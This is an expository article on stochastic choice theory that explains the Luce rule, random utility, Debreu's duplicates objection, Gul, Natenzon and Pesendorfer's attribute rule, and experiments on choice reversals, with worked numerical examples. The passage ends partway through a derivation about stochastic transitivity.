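# Random choice as behavioural optimisation: the attribute rule, limited attention and choice from ranked lists

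## What is random choice, and what does the Luce rule say about it?

Random choice, or stochastic choice, is the branch of decision theory that describes people's choices as probabilities. Classical consumer theory assigns one choice to each set of options, so a person who prefers coffee to tea takes coffee whenever both are available. A theory of random choice assigns a probability to each option, so the same person might take coffee on six mornings out of ten and tea on the other four. The best-known such theory is the rule that psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. In *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) extended it into the attribute rule, under which a person first picks a feature and then an option that has it. They treat the randomness as the behaviour of a consumer with limited cognitive abilities or attention, rather than as measurement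 error.

### People who reverse themselves

A menu is the set of options available on one occasion. If people had fixed preferences without ties and always acted on them, they would always make the same choice from the same menu. In *An Experiment on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, Sippel (1994) tested this with twelve students at the University of Bonn, who came to the laboratory one at a time. Each student filled out ten order sheets with different prices and budgets, choosing from eight goods that included music videos, a computer game, magazines, cola, coffee and sweets. A draw from a bingo cage then decided which sheet counted, and the student spent an hour in the laboratory with nothing to do except consume the goods ordered on it. Because each student made all ten choices at practically the same time, their tastes had little time to change between choices.

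On sheet 7, every price and the budget were 1.15 times what they were on sheet 1, so a student could afford exactly the same bundles on both. Eleven of the twelve students ordered different bundles on the two sheets.

Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson formulated in 1938, someone who buys bundle x when bundle y is also affordable reveals a preference for x over y and must never reveal a preference for y over x. A student who ordered x on sheet 1 and y on sheet 7 violated this axiom. Any theory that assigns a single choice to each menu, however strange that choice, also fails when someone chooses differently from the same menu.

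It is less clear how much the choices of these eleven students show. For six of them this was the only violation, and Sippel grants that they may have been indifferent between the two bundles. Under a weaker axiom that tolerates ties, five of the twelve remained inconsistent. The test was also strict, because the students ordered in grams and minutes, so a few more grams of peanuts made a different bundle. But the results were similar in a second experiment with thirty other students and no repeated menu, where 22 broke the weak axiom and 19 broke even the version that tolerates ties.

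The students took care over their choices. They typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on their orders and went back to correct them, and those who said they disliked coffee or the computer game never ordered it. When Sippel counted a preference as revealed only if the chosen bundle cost at least about 5% more than the one passed over, just one student in the first experiment and three in the second remained inconsistent, though he points out that a looser test also detects less inconsistency. So the students mostly knew what they liked and still did not choose the same thing twice. Gul and colleagues cite this result at the start of their paper, and they aim their theory at reversals that income effects, a taste for variety and changes in expectations don't explain.

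### From values to probabilities

A random choice rule is a function that gives, for every menu, the probability that the person chooses each option in it. The probabilities on a menu add up to one. For example, a customer at a café that serves coffee, tea and juice might choose coffee from the full menu with probability 0.5, tea with 0.3 and juice with 0.2. Her rule also gives probabilities for each menu of two drinks, and the definition doesn't require these to be related to the probabilities for the full menu. A random choice rule has five free numbers when there are three options and 4,097 when there are ten. A theory of random choice is a claim about how these numbers are related.

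Luce's claim is a very strong one. Under the Luce rule each option *a* has a fixed positive value *v*(*a*), and the person chooses it from a menu *A* with a probability equal to its share of the menu's total value:

$$p(a,A)=\frac{v(a)}{\sum_{b\in A}v(b)}$$

If coffee has the value 5, tea 3 and juice 2, the Luce rule gives the probabilities above for the full menu. Without juice, coffee's probability becomes 5/8, or 0.625, and tea's becomes 0.375. Only the ratios between values matter (50, 30 and 20 would give the same probabilities), so ten options now require nine free numbers instead of 4,097.

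The odds of coffee against tea are 5 to 3 whether or not juice is on the menu. Under this property, called constant odds, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Most of the literature calls it independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021) shows that it is equivalent to what Luce called the choice axiom. The axiom says that the probability of choosing an option from a large menu equals the probability that the choice falls within a smaller menu containing that option, times the probability of choosing the option from the smaller menu. In the café, the customer chooses either coffee or tea with probability 0.8, and from those two she chooses coffee with probability 0.625. The product is 0.5, the probability that she chooses coffee from the full menu.

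Luce proved that constant odds are equivalent to the Luce rule, provided that each option has some chance of being chosen over each other option. Suppose we define each drink's value as its odds against juice, so that juice is worth 1, coffee 2.5 and tea 1.5. Since odds do not depend on the menu, the odds of coffee against tea must be 2.5 to 1.5 on any menu that includes juice, and therefore also on any menu that doesn't. Because the probabilities on a menu add up to one, each drink's probability must be its value divided by the total value of the drinks on the menu, which is the Luce rule.

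This makes the rule easy to test. If people choose coffee over tea at 5 to 3 and tea over juice at 3 to 2, the rule implies that they choose coffee over juice at 5 to 2. Real datasets rarely contain every menu, or even every pair. In *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) worked out what the rule implies for whatever menus the data include.

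### Random utility

Random utility theory locates the randomness in tastes. The person draws a preference ranking at random and then picks the best option on the menu by that ranking. Suppose that another café customer wakes up each morning with one of three rankings:

- coffee, then tea, then juice, with probability 0.5;
- tea, then juice, then coffee, with probability 0.3;
- juice, then tea, then coffee, with probability 0.2.

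He chooses from the full menu with the same probabilities as the first customer, but their choices differ once juice is removed. He now has tea whenever he would have had juice, so coffee and tea each have probability 0.5, and the odds of coffee against tea move from 5:3 to 1:1. This change in the odds is consistent with random utility but violates the Luce rule.

Every random utility rule satisfies regularity, which means that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. If a ranking places coffee first among three drinks, it also places coffee first in any pair that includes it, so removing one of the other drinks can't make coffee less likely to be chosen. A customer who chose coffee with probability 0.5 when the only alternative was tea, and with probability 0.6 once the café added juice, would violate regularity, so no lottery over rankings could produce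 that behaviour.

The Luce rule satisfies regularity too, since a new option only enlarges the total that divides each value. In fact every Luce rule is a random utility rule, as Block and Marschak showed in 1960, and there is a standard recipe for building one. Give each option a fixed utility *u*(*a*), add to it an independent random error from the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail), and choose the option with the highest sum. The probabilities come out as

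$$p(a,A)=\frac{e^{u(a)}}{\sum_{b\in A}e^{u(b)}}$$

which is the Luce rule with *v*(*a*) = *e*^*u*(*a*). Econometricians call this formula the multinomial logit model and use it all the time to estimate demand; others know it as softmax.

We can see why Gumbel errors lead to Luce's formula by imagining an alarm clock for each option. A simple transformation turns a Gumbel error into the waiting time for an event that is equally likely to happen at every moment. Picking the option with the highest utility is then the same as picking the one whose clock rings first, where the clock of option *a* rings at the rate *v*(*a*). The chance that a given clock rings first is its share of the total rate, as in Luce's formula. Adding a clock does not change the rates of the others, so the odds between any two existing options stay constant.

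Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret the errors as the mistakes of someone deciding under time pressure, and assume they shrink as the available time grows. Halving the errors has the same effect as squaring the values. The café's 5, 3 and 2 become 25, 9 and 4, and the probability of coffee rises from 0.5 to about 0.66. With unlimited time the errors vanish and the first customer always takes coffee, as she would in the classical theory.

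### Debreu's objection

Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection to the Luce rule in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. His original example used a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony under two different conductors, as Blavatskyy (2024) notes in *Debreu’s choice model*. Later work uses public transport instead.

In the version that Gul and colleagues use, a traveller chooses a bus over the train with probability 0.6, whatever the colour of the bus. The Luce rule can match this only if the values of each bus and the train are in the ratio 3 to 2. If these values are 3 and 2, a menu with the train and buses of three colours has a total value of 11, so the rule gives each bus a probability of 3/11 and the train 2/11, or about 0.18. But a traveller who is indifferent to colour still faces a choice between bus and train, and would still take the train with probability 0.4 and each of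 the three buses with probability 0.2.

The gap widens with every further colour:

| Bus colours on offer | Train, Luce rule | Train, indifferent traveller | Each bus, Luce rule | Each bus, indifferent traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Under the Luce rule, a bus company could take nearly all of the trains' passengers by painting its buses in enough different colours, because the rule treats each colour as a separate option. This is awkward for a model that people use to forecast what will happen when a new product enters the market.

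No other values work, because the ratio of a bus's value to the train's must be 3 to 2 when only one bus is available and 1 to 2 when all three are. Even the order changes, since the traveller is more likely to take a given bus than the train when those are the only two options, but less likely to when all three buses are available.

This traveller's choices are still consistent with random utility. With probability 0.6 she draws a ranking that puts all the buses above the train, with the colours in random order, and with probability 0.4 she draws one that puts the train on top. Regularity also holds, since adding bus colours leaves the train's probability unchanged and lowers the probability of each existing bus. Her choices violate the logit model's assumption that errors are independent. On a day when she prefers one bus to the train, she prefers all of them to the train, but in the logit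 model each colour has a separate error, so the buses get three chances of a high draw and the train gets one.

The buses are duplicates, meaning that one can replace another without changing the choice probabilities of anything else on the menu. Sets of options can be duplicates in the same sense. Researchers who estimate demand call the Luce rule's failure in such cases the duplicates problem. Debreu's example is a thought experiment, but the rule has also failed on real data, and Luce discussed several of the studies in 1977.

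One could defend the Luce rule by merging duplicates first and then applying it to the menu of "bus" and "train". This works in the example because the buses are obviously alike. Gul and colleagues reply that the grouping is rarely so clear, and that it depends on the person choosing, not on the vehicles. If someone cares about colour and not about the means of transport, an analyst would be wrong to group two buses of different colours because they are otherwise alike. Similar options have to compete for the same share of the probability, but the analyst can learn which options are similar only from the person's choices. Can a rule allow for this and still keep what made Luce's attractive, fixed values that hold on every menu?

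## In what sense can someone who chooses at random be optimising?

In classical consumer theory, a person optimises if a single ranking accounts for all her choices. Gul and colleagues also use a single ranking, but theirs determines only which options she is more likely to choose, so her choices may vary from one occasion to another. They call this "behavioral optimization" and attribute the variation to limits on her cognition and attention.

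The theory concerns only the variation in choices that remains when the record is accurate and the circumstances are the same. A customer who orders tea because she has a cold, for instance, is solving a new problem, so the theory does not cover her switch to tea.

Limits on cognition and attention motivate the theory, but the model's only inputs are choice probabilities, and none of its symbols stands for attention, memory, time or effort. It assigns the same values to a customer whose mind wanders and a customer who rolls a die if they choose with the same frequencies. So "optimising" has to refer to a property of the choice probabilities.

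### A ranking that survives a change of rivals

Gul and colleagues look for a stochastic preference in the choice probabilities. Coffee is stochastically preferred to tea if coffee is more likely to be chosen than tea would be against the same rivals, whatever those rivals are. The café customer has values of 5 for coffee, 3 for tea and 2 for juice. Against juice alone, she chooses coffee with probability 0.71 and tea with probability 0.6. If the café adds lemonade, with a value of 5, to the rivals, the probabilities fall to 0.42 for coffee and 0.3 for tea, but coffee's is still higher.

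The same comparison works for sets of options. Write *p*(*A*, *A*∪*C*) for the probability that a choice from the combined menu of *A* and *C* falls in *A*. Context independence is the requirement that

$$p(A,A\cup C)\ge p(B,B\cup C)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(A,A\cup D)\ge p(B,B\cup D)$$

for all non-empty sets of rivals *C* and *D* that share no options with *A* or *B*. In words, if *A* does at least as well as *B* against one set of rivals, it does at least as well against every other.

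Every Luce rule meets this requirement. The probability of choosing from *A* is the total value of *A* divided by the total value of *A* and its rivals. So if two sets face the same rivals, the one with the higher total is more likely to be chosen from, whatever those rivals are.

Debreu's traveller, who doesn't care about the colour of buses, fails this condition. When the only rival is a blue bus, she chooses a red bus over it with probability 0.5 and the train over it with probability 0.4. When the rivals are a blue bus and a yellow one, she chooses the red bus with probability 1/3 and the train still with probability 0.4. The red bus does better in the first case and the train in the second, so she has no stochastic preference between them, although her behaviour isn't confused.

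### From comparisons to numbers

Context independence looks much weaker than constant odds. Constant odds fixes a ratio exactly, while context independence only concerns which of two probabilities is larger. Gul and colleagues show that the difference disappears if there are enough options. Their condition, richness, is that for every non-empty set *A*, every set *C* and every number δ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a set *B* such that

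$$B\cap C=\varnothing\quad\text{and}\quad p(A,A\cup B)=\delta$$

So we can always find rivals, among options not already in use, that bring the probability of choosing from *A* to exactly the level we want. By their Theorem 1, a rich random choice rule satisfies context independence if and only if it is a Luce rule.

The hard part is deriving the Luce rule from context independence. The proof works much like weighing objects on a balance with identical small weights.

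The weights are sets of options that tie. For any set *A*₁, richness supplies a separate set *A*₂ that ties with it, meaning that a choice from the two together falls in each with probability 1/2. It then supplies an *A*₃ that ties with *A*₂, and so on. *A*₁ and *A*₃ do equally well against *A*₂, so by context independence they rank equally. If *A*₁ beat *A*₃ head to head, it would do better against *A*₃ than *A*₂ does, and so would rank above *A*₂. *A*₃, as its equal, would also rank above *A*₂. But *A*₃ would do worse against *A*₁ than *A*₂ does, which is a contradiction. So all the sets tie.

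The next step is to show that when *n* of these sets are on the menu together, each has probability 1/*n*. This is not automatic. A traveller could be indifferent between bus and train and choose each of two buses and a train with probability 1/2 in every pair, yet choose the train half the time when all three are available. The proof rules this out with four tied sets, labelled *C*₁ to *C*₄ from most to least probable on their joint menu:

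1. On the menu of *C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₃, add up the probabilities of the three possible pairs. Each set belongs to two pairs, so the total is 2. The total on the menu of *C*₂, *C*₃ and *C*₄ is also 2.
2. Because of the labelling and context independence, *C*₁ and *C*₂ together are at least as probable on the first menu as *C*₃ and *C*₄ are on the second. The same holds for *C*₁ and *C*₃ against *C*₂ and *C*₄, and the pair *C*₂ and *C*₃ is equally probable on both.
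3. Since the totals are equal, none of these comparisons can be strict. The pairs therefore tie, and each of the four sets has probability 1/4.

Repeated doubling extends the argument to larger numbers of sets. For the numbers in between, richness provides the extra sets that the argument needs. Any *k* of *n* tied sets therefore have a combined probability of *k*/*n*.

We can measure the value of any set against a reference set with value 1. If *n* tied pieces together tie with the reference, each piece is worth 1/*n*, and a set that ties with *k* pieces is worth *k*/*n*. If *A* ties with *k* pieces and *B* with *m*, the probability of choosing from *A* rather than *B* is *k*/(*k* + *m*). With juice as the reference and two pieces tying with it, coffee ties with five pieces and tea with three, so the customer chooses coffee over tea with probability 5/8, as under the Luce rule. Some values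 are irrational, so no whole number of pieces matches them exactly. But we can bound such a value between fractions just below and just above it, and as the fractions get closer to it, only one probability remains possible.

Richness is a strong assumption because it requires infinitely many options, some with almost no appeal. To bring the probability of choosing coffee to 0.999, we need a rival with 1/999 of coffee's value, and cafés don't sell such drinks. In one of Gul and colleagues' examples, the options are lotteries over trips that differ in speed and comfort, and at least one trip is so slow or so uncomfortable that its value is zero. We can make a lottery's value as small as we like by making this trip likely enough.

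They compare the condition to the assumption in Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of subjective probability that we can divide the world into events as unlikely as we please, for instance with a long series of coin tosses. Both are idealisations that make it possible to calibrate exact numbers.

The theorem fails when there are only a few options. Suppose the café sells just coffee, tea and juice. When we compare coffee with tea, juice is the only possible rival, so there is no second set of rivals that could change the ranking. The customer who draws one of three rankings each morning therefore satisfies context independence, even though removing juice moves his odds of coffee against tea from 5:3 to 1:1. Gul and colleagues regard such cases as artefacts of a sparse setting. That is fair enough for a theory, but real data are always sparse, so satisfying context independence in them is weak evidence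 for the Luce rule. Checking whether the odds stay constant is the sharper test.

### Optimal choice with a tie-break

A different result ties Luce's axiom to classical rationality without any need for richness. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, dropped Luce's assumption that every option has some chance against every other, and asked what the choice axiom implies by itself. They proved that it is equivalent to a two-stage procedure:

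$$p(a,A)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{v(a)}{\sum_{b\in\Gamma(A)}v(b)} & \text{if } a\in\Gamma(A)\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here Γ(*A*) is the set of options that the person ever chooses from the menu *A*. This set has to obey the weak axiom of revealed preference, so it consists of the best options by some fixed ranking. The person then breaks the tie among them with fixed Luce values. For example, a customer who ranks coffee and tea equally and juice below them might choose coffee with probability 5/8, tea with probability 3/8 and juice never, although she would choose juice over a drink she ranks lower. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) extended the underlying link between Luce's axiom and conditional probability to infinite menus.

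This gives a clear sense in which a Luce chooser optimises, but it is hard to reconcile with Gul and colleagues' view that the values measure desirability. Context independence and richness together imply that every option on a menu has a positive probability. All options then belong to Γ(*A*), so they are equally good and the values only describe how the person breaks ties. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest that such values might reflect past experiences and mental associations that have no bearing on which option is better. A customer who likes coffee more than juice can have the same choice probabilities as one who is indifferent but reaches for coffee out of habit, so we can't tell from the data which interpretation is right.

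### Randomising on purpose

People may choose at random because they prefer to. Machina (1985), in *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries*, proposed that a person with fixed preferences over lotteries may prefer a mixture of two options to either one. An expected-utility maximiser never does, because she values a mixture at the weighted average of the values of its parts. But suppose someone scores gambles on two criteria and values each gamble at its lower score. If one gamble scores 10 and 2, and the other scores 2 and 10, she values each at 2. If a coin flip between them scores their average on each criterion, it scores 6 on both, so she prefers the coin flip.

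*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea into a general model and shows that deliberate randomisation of this kind must violate regularity. An option can become more likely to be chosen when something that complements it is added to the menu, which no random utility rule allows.

Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, describe a person who picks the probabilities themselves. She solves

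$$\max_{p}\ \sum_{a\in A}\big[u(a)\,p(a)-c(p(a))\big]$$

where the probabilities add up to one and *c* is a convex cost function. The first term is expected utility, which on its own would push all the probability onto the best option. The cost pulls her back towards spreading it out.

If the cost is *c*(*q*) = *ηq* ln *q*, the solution is exactly the Luce rule. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one option to another gains nothing, so *u*(*a*) − *η*(ln *p*(*a*) + 1) must be the same for every option on the menu. This makes *p*(*a*) proportional to *e*^(*u*(*a*)/*η*), which is the option's Luce value. The Luce rule therefore solves a maximisation problem, a result that Gul and colleagues' theorem does not establish.

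Other cost functions give other rules. Fudenberg and colleagues show that, when every option has a positive probability and the data include all menus of two and three options, choices fit this model if and only if some increasing rescaling of the probabilities makes the odds between any two options the same in every menu that contains both.

The cost function, though, may represent a taste for mixing, the caution of someone who is unsure of her own utility and guards against the worst case, or the effort of carrying out a decision without mistakes. A person who randomises on purpose and a person who makes mistakes because avoiding them takes effort can solve the same problem and choose with the same probabilities.

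### Noise in the brain's valuation

Other theories locate the randomness in the nervous system. *Modeling Imprecision in Perception, Valuation, and Choice* (Woodford, 2020) draws on psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities relate to what people report about them. People asked which of two lights is brighter make more errors when the lights are close in brightness, and the same may be true when they compare the values of two options. In their draft review *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise* (2026), Oprea and Woodford argue that the brain must represent information imprecisely because its cognitive resources are limited, and that this imprecision can explain random choice as well as many anomalies of behavioural economics.

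Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016), in *Rational Imprecision*, give a mechanism. Recordings from primates suggest that some brain regions represent the value of an option relative to the other options available, by dividing it by a factor that depends on the whole menu. In their model the person chooses the option with the highest

$$\frac{v(a)}{F(A)}+\varepsilon_a$$

where *F*(*A*) is the menu's factor and the errors are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution. The odds of *a* against *b* are then *e*^((*v*(*a*) − *v*(*b*))/*F*(*A*)). If the values differ by 2, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 when the factor is 2, and about 1.6 to 1 when it is 4. A larger factor makes the values harder to tell apart. With the same factor on every menu, the model reduces to the Luce rule.

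They prove that this noisy brain behaves exactly like someone who maximises expected value minus a cost of precision. The cost is the reduction in entropy (a measure of how random the choice is) multiplied by *F*(*A*). They trace it to thermodynamics, since reducing entropy takes energy. This is hard to believe as an explanation of café orders, because the physical minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit and a brain runs on roughly 20 watts. But the equivalence doesn't depend on where the cost comes from.

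In both this model and perturbed utility, an option that is more likely to be chosen than another on one menu is more likely to be chosen on every menu that contains both. Neither can describe Debreu's traveller, because whether she is more likely to take a given bus than the train depends on how many buses are on the menu.

### The same question, three times in a row

The explanations make different predictions when people know they are answering the same question again. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested this with 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students chose between pairs of lotteries whose payoffs depended on a four-sided die. In some pairs one lottery was at least as good on every roll or clearly better overall, while in four "hard" pairs neither was clearly better. In one hard pair, the riskier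 lottery paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal chances, and the safer one paid between 32 and 56. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar.

In one part of the experiment, students saw each question three times, far apart and without warning. In a later part, the experimenters told them that they would see each question three times in a row. Only one randomly selected round from these two parts counted for payment, so an expected-utility maximiser could not gain by varying her answers.

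When the repetitions of a question were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question. When the repetitions were announced and came in a row, 71% did. Nearly all the switching was on hard questions. The students could also sometimes pay one token to let a simulated coin decide for them, and 29% did so at least once.

Agranov and Ortoleva argue that neither changing tastes nor limited cognition can explain the 71%. Moods rarely change within seconds, and someone who has just worked out which lottery she prefers has no reason to work it out again. Response times support this argument. When a hard question was repeated in a row, the median time was 7 seconds for the first answer and 2 seconds for the later ones, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. Two independent coders also classified the explanations of students who switched when a question was repeated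 in a row. Of the 52 students whose explanations they classified the same way, 41 wrote that they had switched deliberately, mostly to hedge or diversify, and none called it a mistake.

Under the study's classification, 61% of the students fit only deliberate randomisation, because they switched answers in both parts of the experiment. Another 23% switched only when the repetitions were far apart, as theories of changing tastes or limited cognition predict, and 6% never switched. Even when 26 students at the California Institute of Technology answered one hard question three times for ten times the money, half switched.

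The argument depends on assumptions about time. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a random utility model could fit their data if it drew new tastes for each screen, even when the person knows that the question is the same. Gul and colleagues' model, which Agranov and Ortoleva list under bounded rationality, makes no assumptions about timing, so the experiment does not contradict its formula. But the experiment does cast doubt on the model's motivation, because a student who takes two seconds to switch and then explains that she was hedging has not overlooked anything.

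Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, defend noisy valuation. They point out that the hard pairs in the original experiment differed by at most 7.25 tokens in expected value, and the easy pairs by at least 15. "Hard" may therefore just mean close in value, which is where noise should produce the most switching. They gave 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs, including many of intermediate difficulty, and repeated each pair four times without announcing it. Switching became more common as the estimated utilities got closer.

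The same students later chose a mixture directly, by picking an urn that gave one lottery a chance of 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. They picked a genuine mixture in 945 cases, and it matched how often the person had chosen each lottery before in only 15% of them. Even a person who randomised with exactly the right probabilities would match only about 40% of the time over four choices, but 15% is far below that. In 61% of the 945 cases, the person had previously chosen the same lottery all four times. In a further experiment, 221 participants took a costly coin flip only 4.5% of the time it was available.

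Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomise when the possibility is made obvious, and their new experiments do not repeat the questions in a row. They suggest that the brain may sample values afresh each time, or that participants may think they ought to vary their answers when the repetitions are announced. Neither suggestion fits well with what the students wrote about hedging. Most plausibly, people sometimes mix on purpose when they know a question will be repeated, and imprecise valuation causes most of the switching when they don't. Sippel's students probably didn't know they were facing the same choice twice, because the two equivalent order sheets showed different prices. Their reversals are therefore better evidence for the limits that Gul and colleagues have in mind than for a taste for randomising.

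## How does the attribute rule assign choice probabilities?

The attribute rule keeps Luce's fixed values but assigns them to attributes, features that several options can share, such as being a bus. A person first draws one of the attributes on the menu, with a probability proportional to its value, and then draws an option that has it. Debreu's traveller, who doesn't care about colour, first draws either "bus" or "train", so an extra colour of bus takes probability only from the other buses.

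### The formula

Each attribute *x* has an attribute value *w*ₓ, a positive number that Gul and colleagues interpret as its desirability. Each option *a* also has an attribute intensity *η*ₓ(*a*), a whole number that measures how strongly it has *x*. The intensity is 0 if the option lacks the attribute. Write *X*(*a*) for the attributes that option *a* has, and *X*(*A*) for those that at least one option on the menu *A* has. The probability of choosing *a* from *A* is then

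$$p(a,A)=\sum_{x\in X(a)}\frac{w_x}{\sum_{y\in X(A)}w_y}\cdot\frac{\eta_x(a)}{\sum_{b\in A}\eta_x(b)}$$

An option's choice probability is the sum of the contributions of its attributes. Each attribute contributes its share of the total value of all attributes on the menu, multiplied by the option's share of that attribute's total intensity on the menu.

Each fraction is a Luce rule, one for attributes and one for the options that share an attribute. Values and intensities are the same on every menu, and the menu only determines which of them enter the totals. As with Luce values, only ratios matter, so doubling all the attribute values, or every option's intensity for one attribute, doesn't change any probability.

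For Debreu's traveller, let "bus" have value 3 and "train" value 2, and set all intensities to 1. With one bus on the menu, she takes it with probability 3/5 × 1 = 0.6. With three buses, she still draws "bus" with probability 3/5 but then picks each bus a third of the time, so each has probability 3/5 × 1/3 = 0.2. The train has probability 2/5 × 1 = 0.4 in both cases, which a Luce rule could not produce because adding buses would lower the train's probability.

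The first draw narrows the menu to the options that have the drawn attribute. Vu (2025) shows in *Random Collection* that this step is equivalent to drawing a category from a fixed list and redrawing whenever the menu has nothing in that category. The traveller could draw from "bus", "train" and "ferry" every morning, and draw again if "ferry" comes up in a town without a harbour. Vu interprets the attribute values as salience and Gul and colleagues interpret them as desirability, but the formula is the same.

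### Three airlines and two destinations

The buses and the train have one attribute each, but in another of Gul and colleagues' examples, an option has two. A traveller likes two destinations equally and doesn't care which airline she flies with. Airline *r* serves both, *s* serves only the first and *t* only the second. The attributes are "flies to the first destination" and "flies to the second", each with value 1, and all intensities are 1.

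Suppose only *r* and *s* are available. Half the time she draws the first destination, which both airlines serve, and she picks each equally often. The other half she draws the second destination, which only *r* serves, so she picks *r*. She therefore chooses *r* with probability 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. The same calculation gives *r* a probability of 3/4 against *t*.

When all three airlines are available, *r* has a competitor on each route. Its probability is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and *s* and *t* have 1/4 each.

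Under the attribute rule, adding *t* to the menu takes no passengers from *s*, because *t* doesn't fly to the first destination. *s* stays at 1/4, all of *t*'s passengers come from *r*, and the odds of *r* against *s* fall from 3:1 to 2:1. A Luce rule that matched the probabilities in the two pairs would need values of 3 for *r* and 1 each for *s* and *t*, so it would give *r* a probability of 3/5 on the full menu. Under that rule, adding *t* would reduce the shares of *r* and *s* by the same percentage.

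Together, *s* and *t* are a duplicate of *r*, although neither is on its own. An airline *u* that flies only to the first destination shows this. If its only rival is *r*, she chooses *u* with probability 1/4. That probability stays the same if *s* and *t* replace *r*, because *u* then shares the first destination with *s* instead.

### When the Luce rule returns

A new option takes probability from the existing options that share its attributes. If it also brings new attributes, these add to the total value of the attributes and so lower the probability of every existing option by the same percentage. Suppose a ferry with its own attribute, worth 5, joins the three buses and the train. The total value rises from 5 to 10, so each bus falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the train from 0.4 to 0.2, which leaves the odds between them unchanged.

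If no two options share an attribute, an option's share of the intensity is always 1 for every attribute it has. The formula becomes

$$p(a,A)=\frac{\sum_{x\in X(a)}w_x}{\sum_{b\in A}\sum_{x\in X(b)}w_x}$$

This is the Luce rule, and an option's Luce value is the total value of its attributes. The café customer from earlier fits this case if each drink has one attribute of its own.

The attribute rule also reduces to the Luce rule when all the options on a menu have the same single attribute. The person is then certain to draw that attribute, and the intensities act as Luce values. In other cases, the odds between two options can depend on what else is on the menu, as in the bus and airline examples.

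### What the intensities do

All the intensities so far have been 0 or 1. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) retells a story by Savage that gives a reason to use other numbers. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for small improvements such as a bell. The child immediately chooses the second bicycle over the first, but still hesitates between the second bicycle and the pony.

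The Luce rule can't describe this child's choices. Under the rule, if the child is equally likely to choose the plain bicycle or the pony, the two have the same value. So if the child chooses the bicycle with the bell over the plain one 99% of the time, the child must also choose it over the pony 99% of the time, just because of the bell.

Suppose the attributes "bicycle" and "pony" each have a value of 1, and the intensity of "bicycle" is 99 for the bicycle with the bell and 1 for the plain one. Under the attribute rule, when offered two options, the child takes the bicycle with the bell over the plain one 99% of the time and either bicycle over the pony 50% of the time. When all three are available, the probabilities are 0.5 for the pony, 0.495 for the bicycle with the bell and 0.005 for the plain one.

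The number 99 describes how the child chooses between bicycles. It doesn't affect how often the child draws "bicycle", and it doesn't mean that a bell makes something 99 times as much of a bicycle.

One can also read intensities as counts, which explains why Gul and colleagues restrict them to whole numbers. If an option's only attribute has an intensity of 4, replacing the option with four that each have only that attribute, with intensity 1, would not change the probability of choosing anything else on the menu. If the option also has a second attribute with intensity 1, the replacement needs a fifth option that has only the second attribute.

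Suppose two hotels compete and only one has a pool. Under the attribute rule, that hotel gets the whole "pool" share, even if its pool is tiny. It is hard to accept that shrinking the pool would leave this share unchanged until the pool disappeared, and that the hotel would then lose all of it at once. If the other hotel builds a pool with nine times the intensity, the first hotel's part of the share drops to a tenth. The rule suits features that an option either has or lacks better than it suits features like size or speed. *LESS is More* (2020) tries to keep the rule's treatment of duplicates while extending it to features that vary continuously.

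### A cycle

Unequal intensities can also make choices go round in a circle. Gul and colleagues construct an example with three options and three attributes, each with the value 1. We can think of the options as holidays, with these intensities:

| Holiday | Beach | Museums | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| *s* | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| *t* | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose the menu has only *r* and *s*. All three attributes are present, so the person draws each with probability 1/3. If she draws "beach", she picks *r* with probability 4/5. If she draws "food", she picks *r* for certain, and if she draws "museums", she picks *s*. The probability of *r* is therefore

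$$\frac13\cdot\frac45+\frac13\cdot 1+\frac13\cdot 0=\frac35$$

*s* and *t* share the attribute "museums", where *s* has the 4 and *t* has the 1, so she chooses *s* over *t* with probability 3/5. *t* and *r* share "food", where *t* has the 4, so she chooses *t* over *r* with probability 3/5. She therefore tends to choose *r* over *s*, *s* over *t*, and *t* over *r*. When all three are on the menu, she chooses each with probability 1/3.

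The cycle arises because a weak attribute helps an option much more against a rival that lacks it than against a rival that has more of it. Holiday *r* has mediocre food. Against *s*, which offers almost nothing on food, *r* gets the full third of the probability that goes to "food", but against *t*, whose food is better, it gets only a fifth of that third.

These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses *r* over *s* more than half the time, and *s* over *t* more than half the time, also chooses *r* over *t* more than half the time.

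No such cycle is possible if all options that have an attribute have it with equal intensity. In a choice between two options, each then gets half the share of any attribute they have in common. Writing *W*(*r*) for the total value of the attributes of *r*, and *W*(*r*,*s*) for the total value of the attributes that at least one of the two has, we can rearrange the formula to get

$$p(r,\{r,s\})=\frac12+\frac{W(r)-W(s)}{2\,W(r,s)}$$

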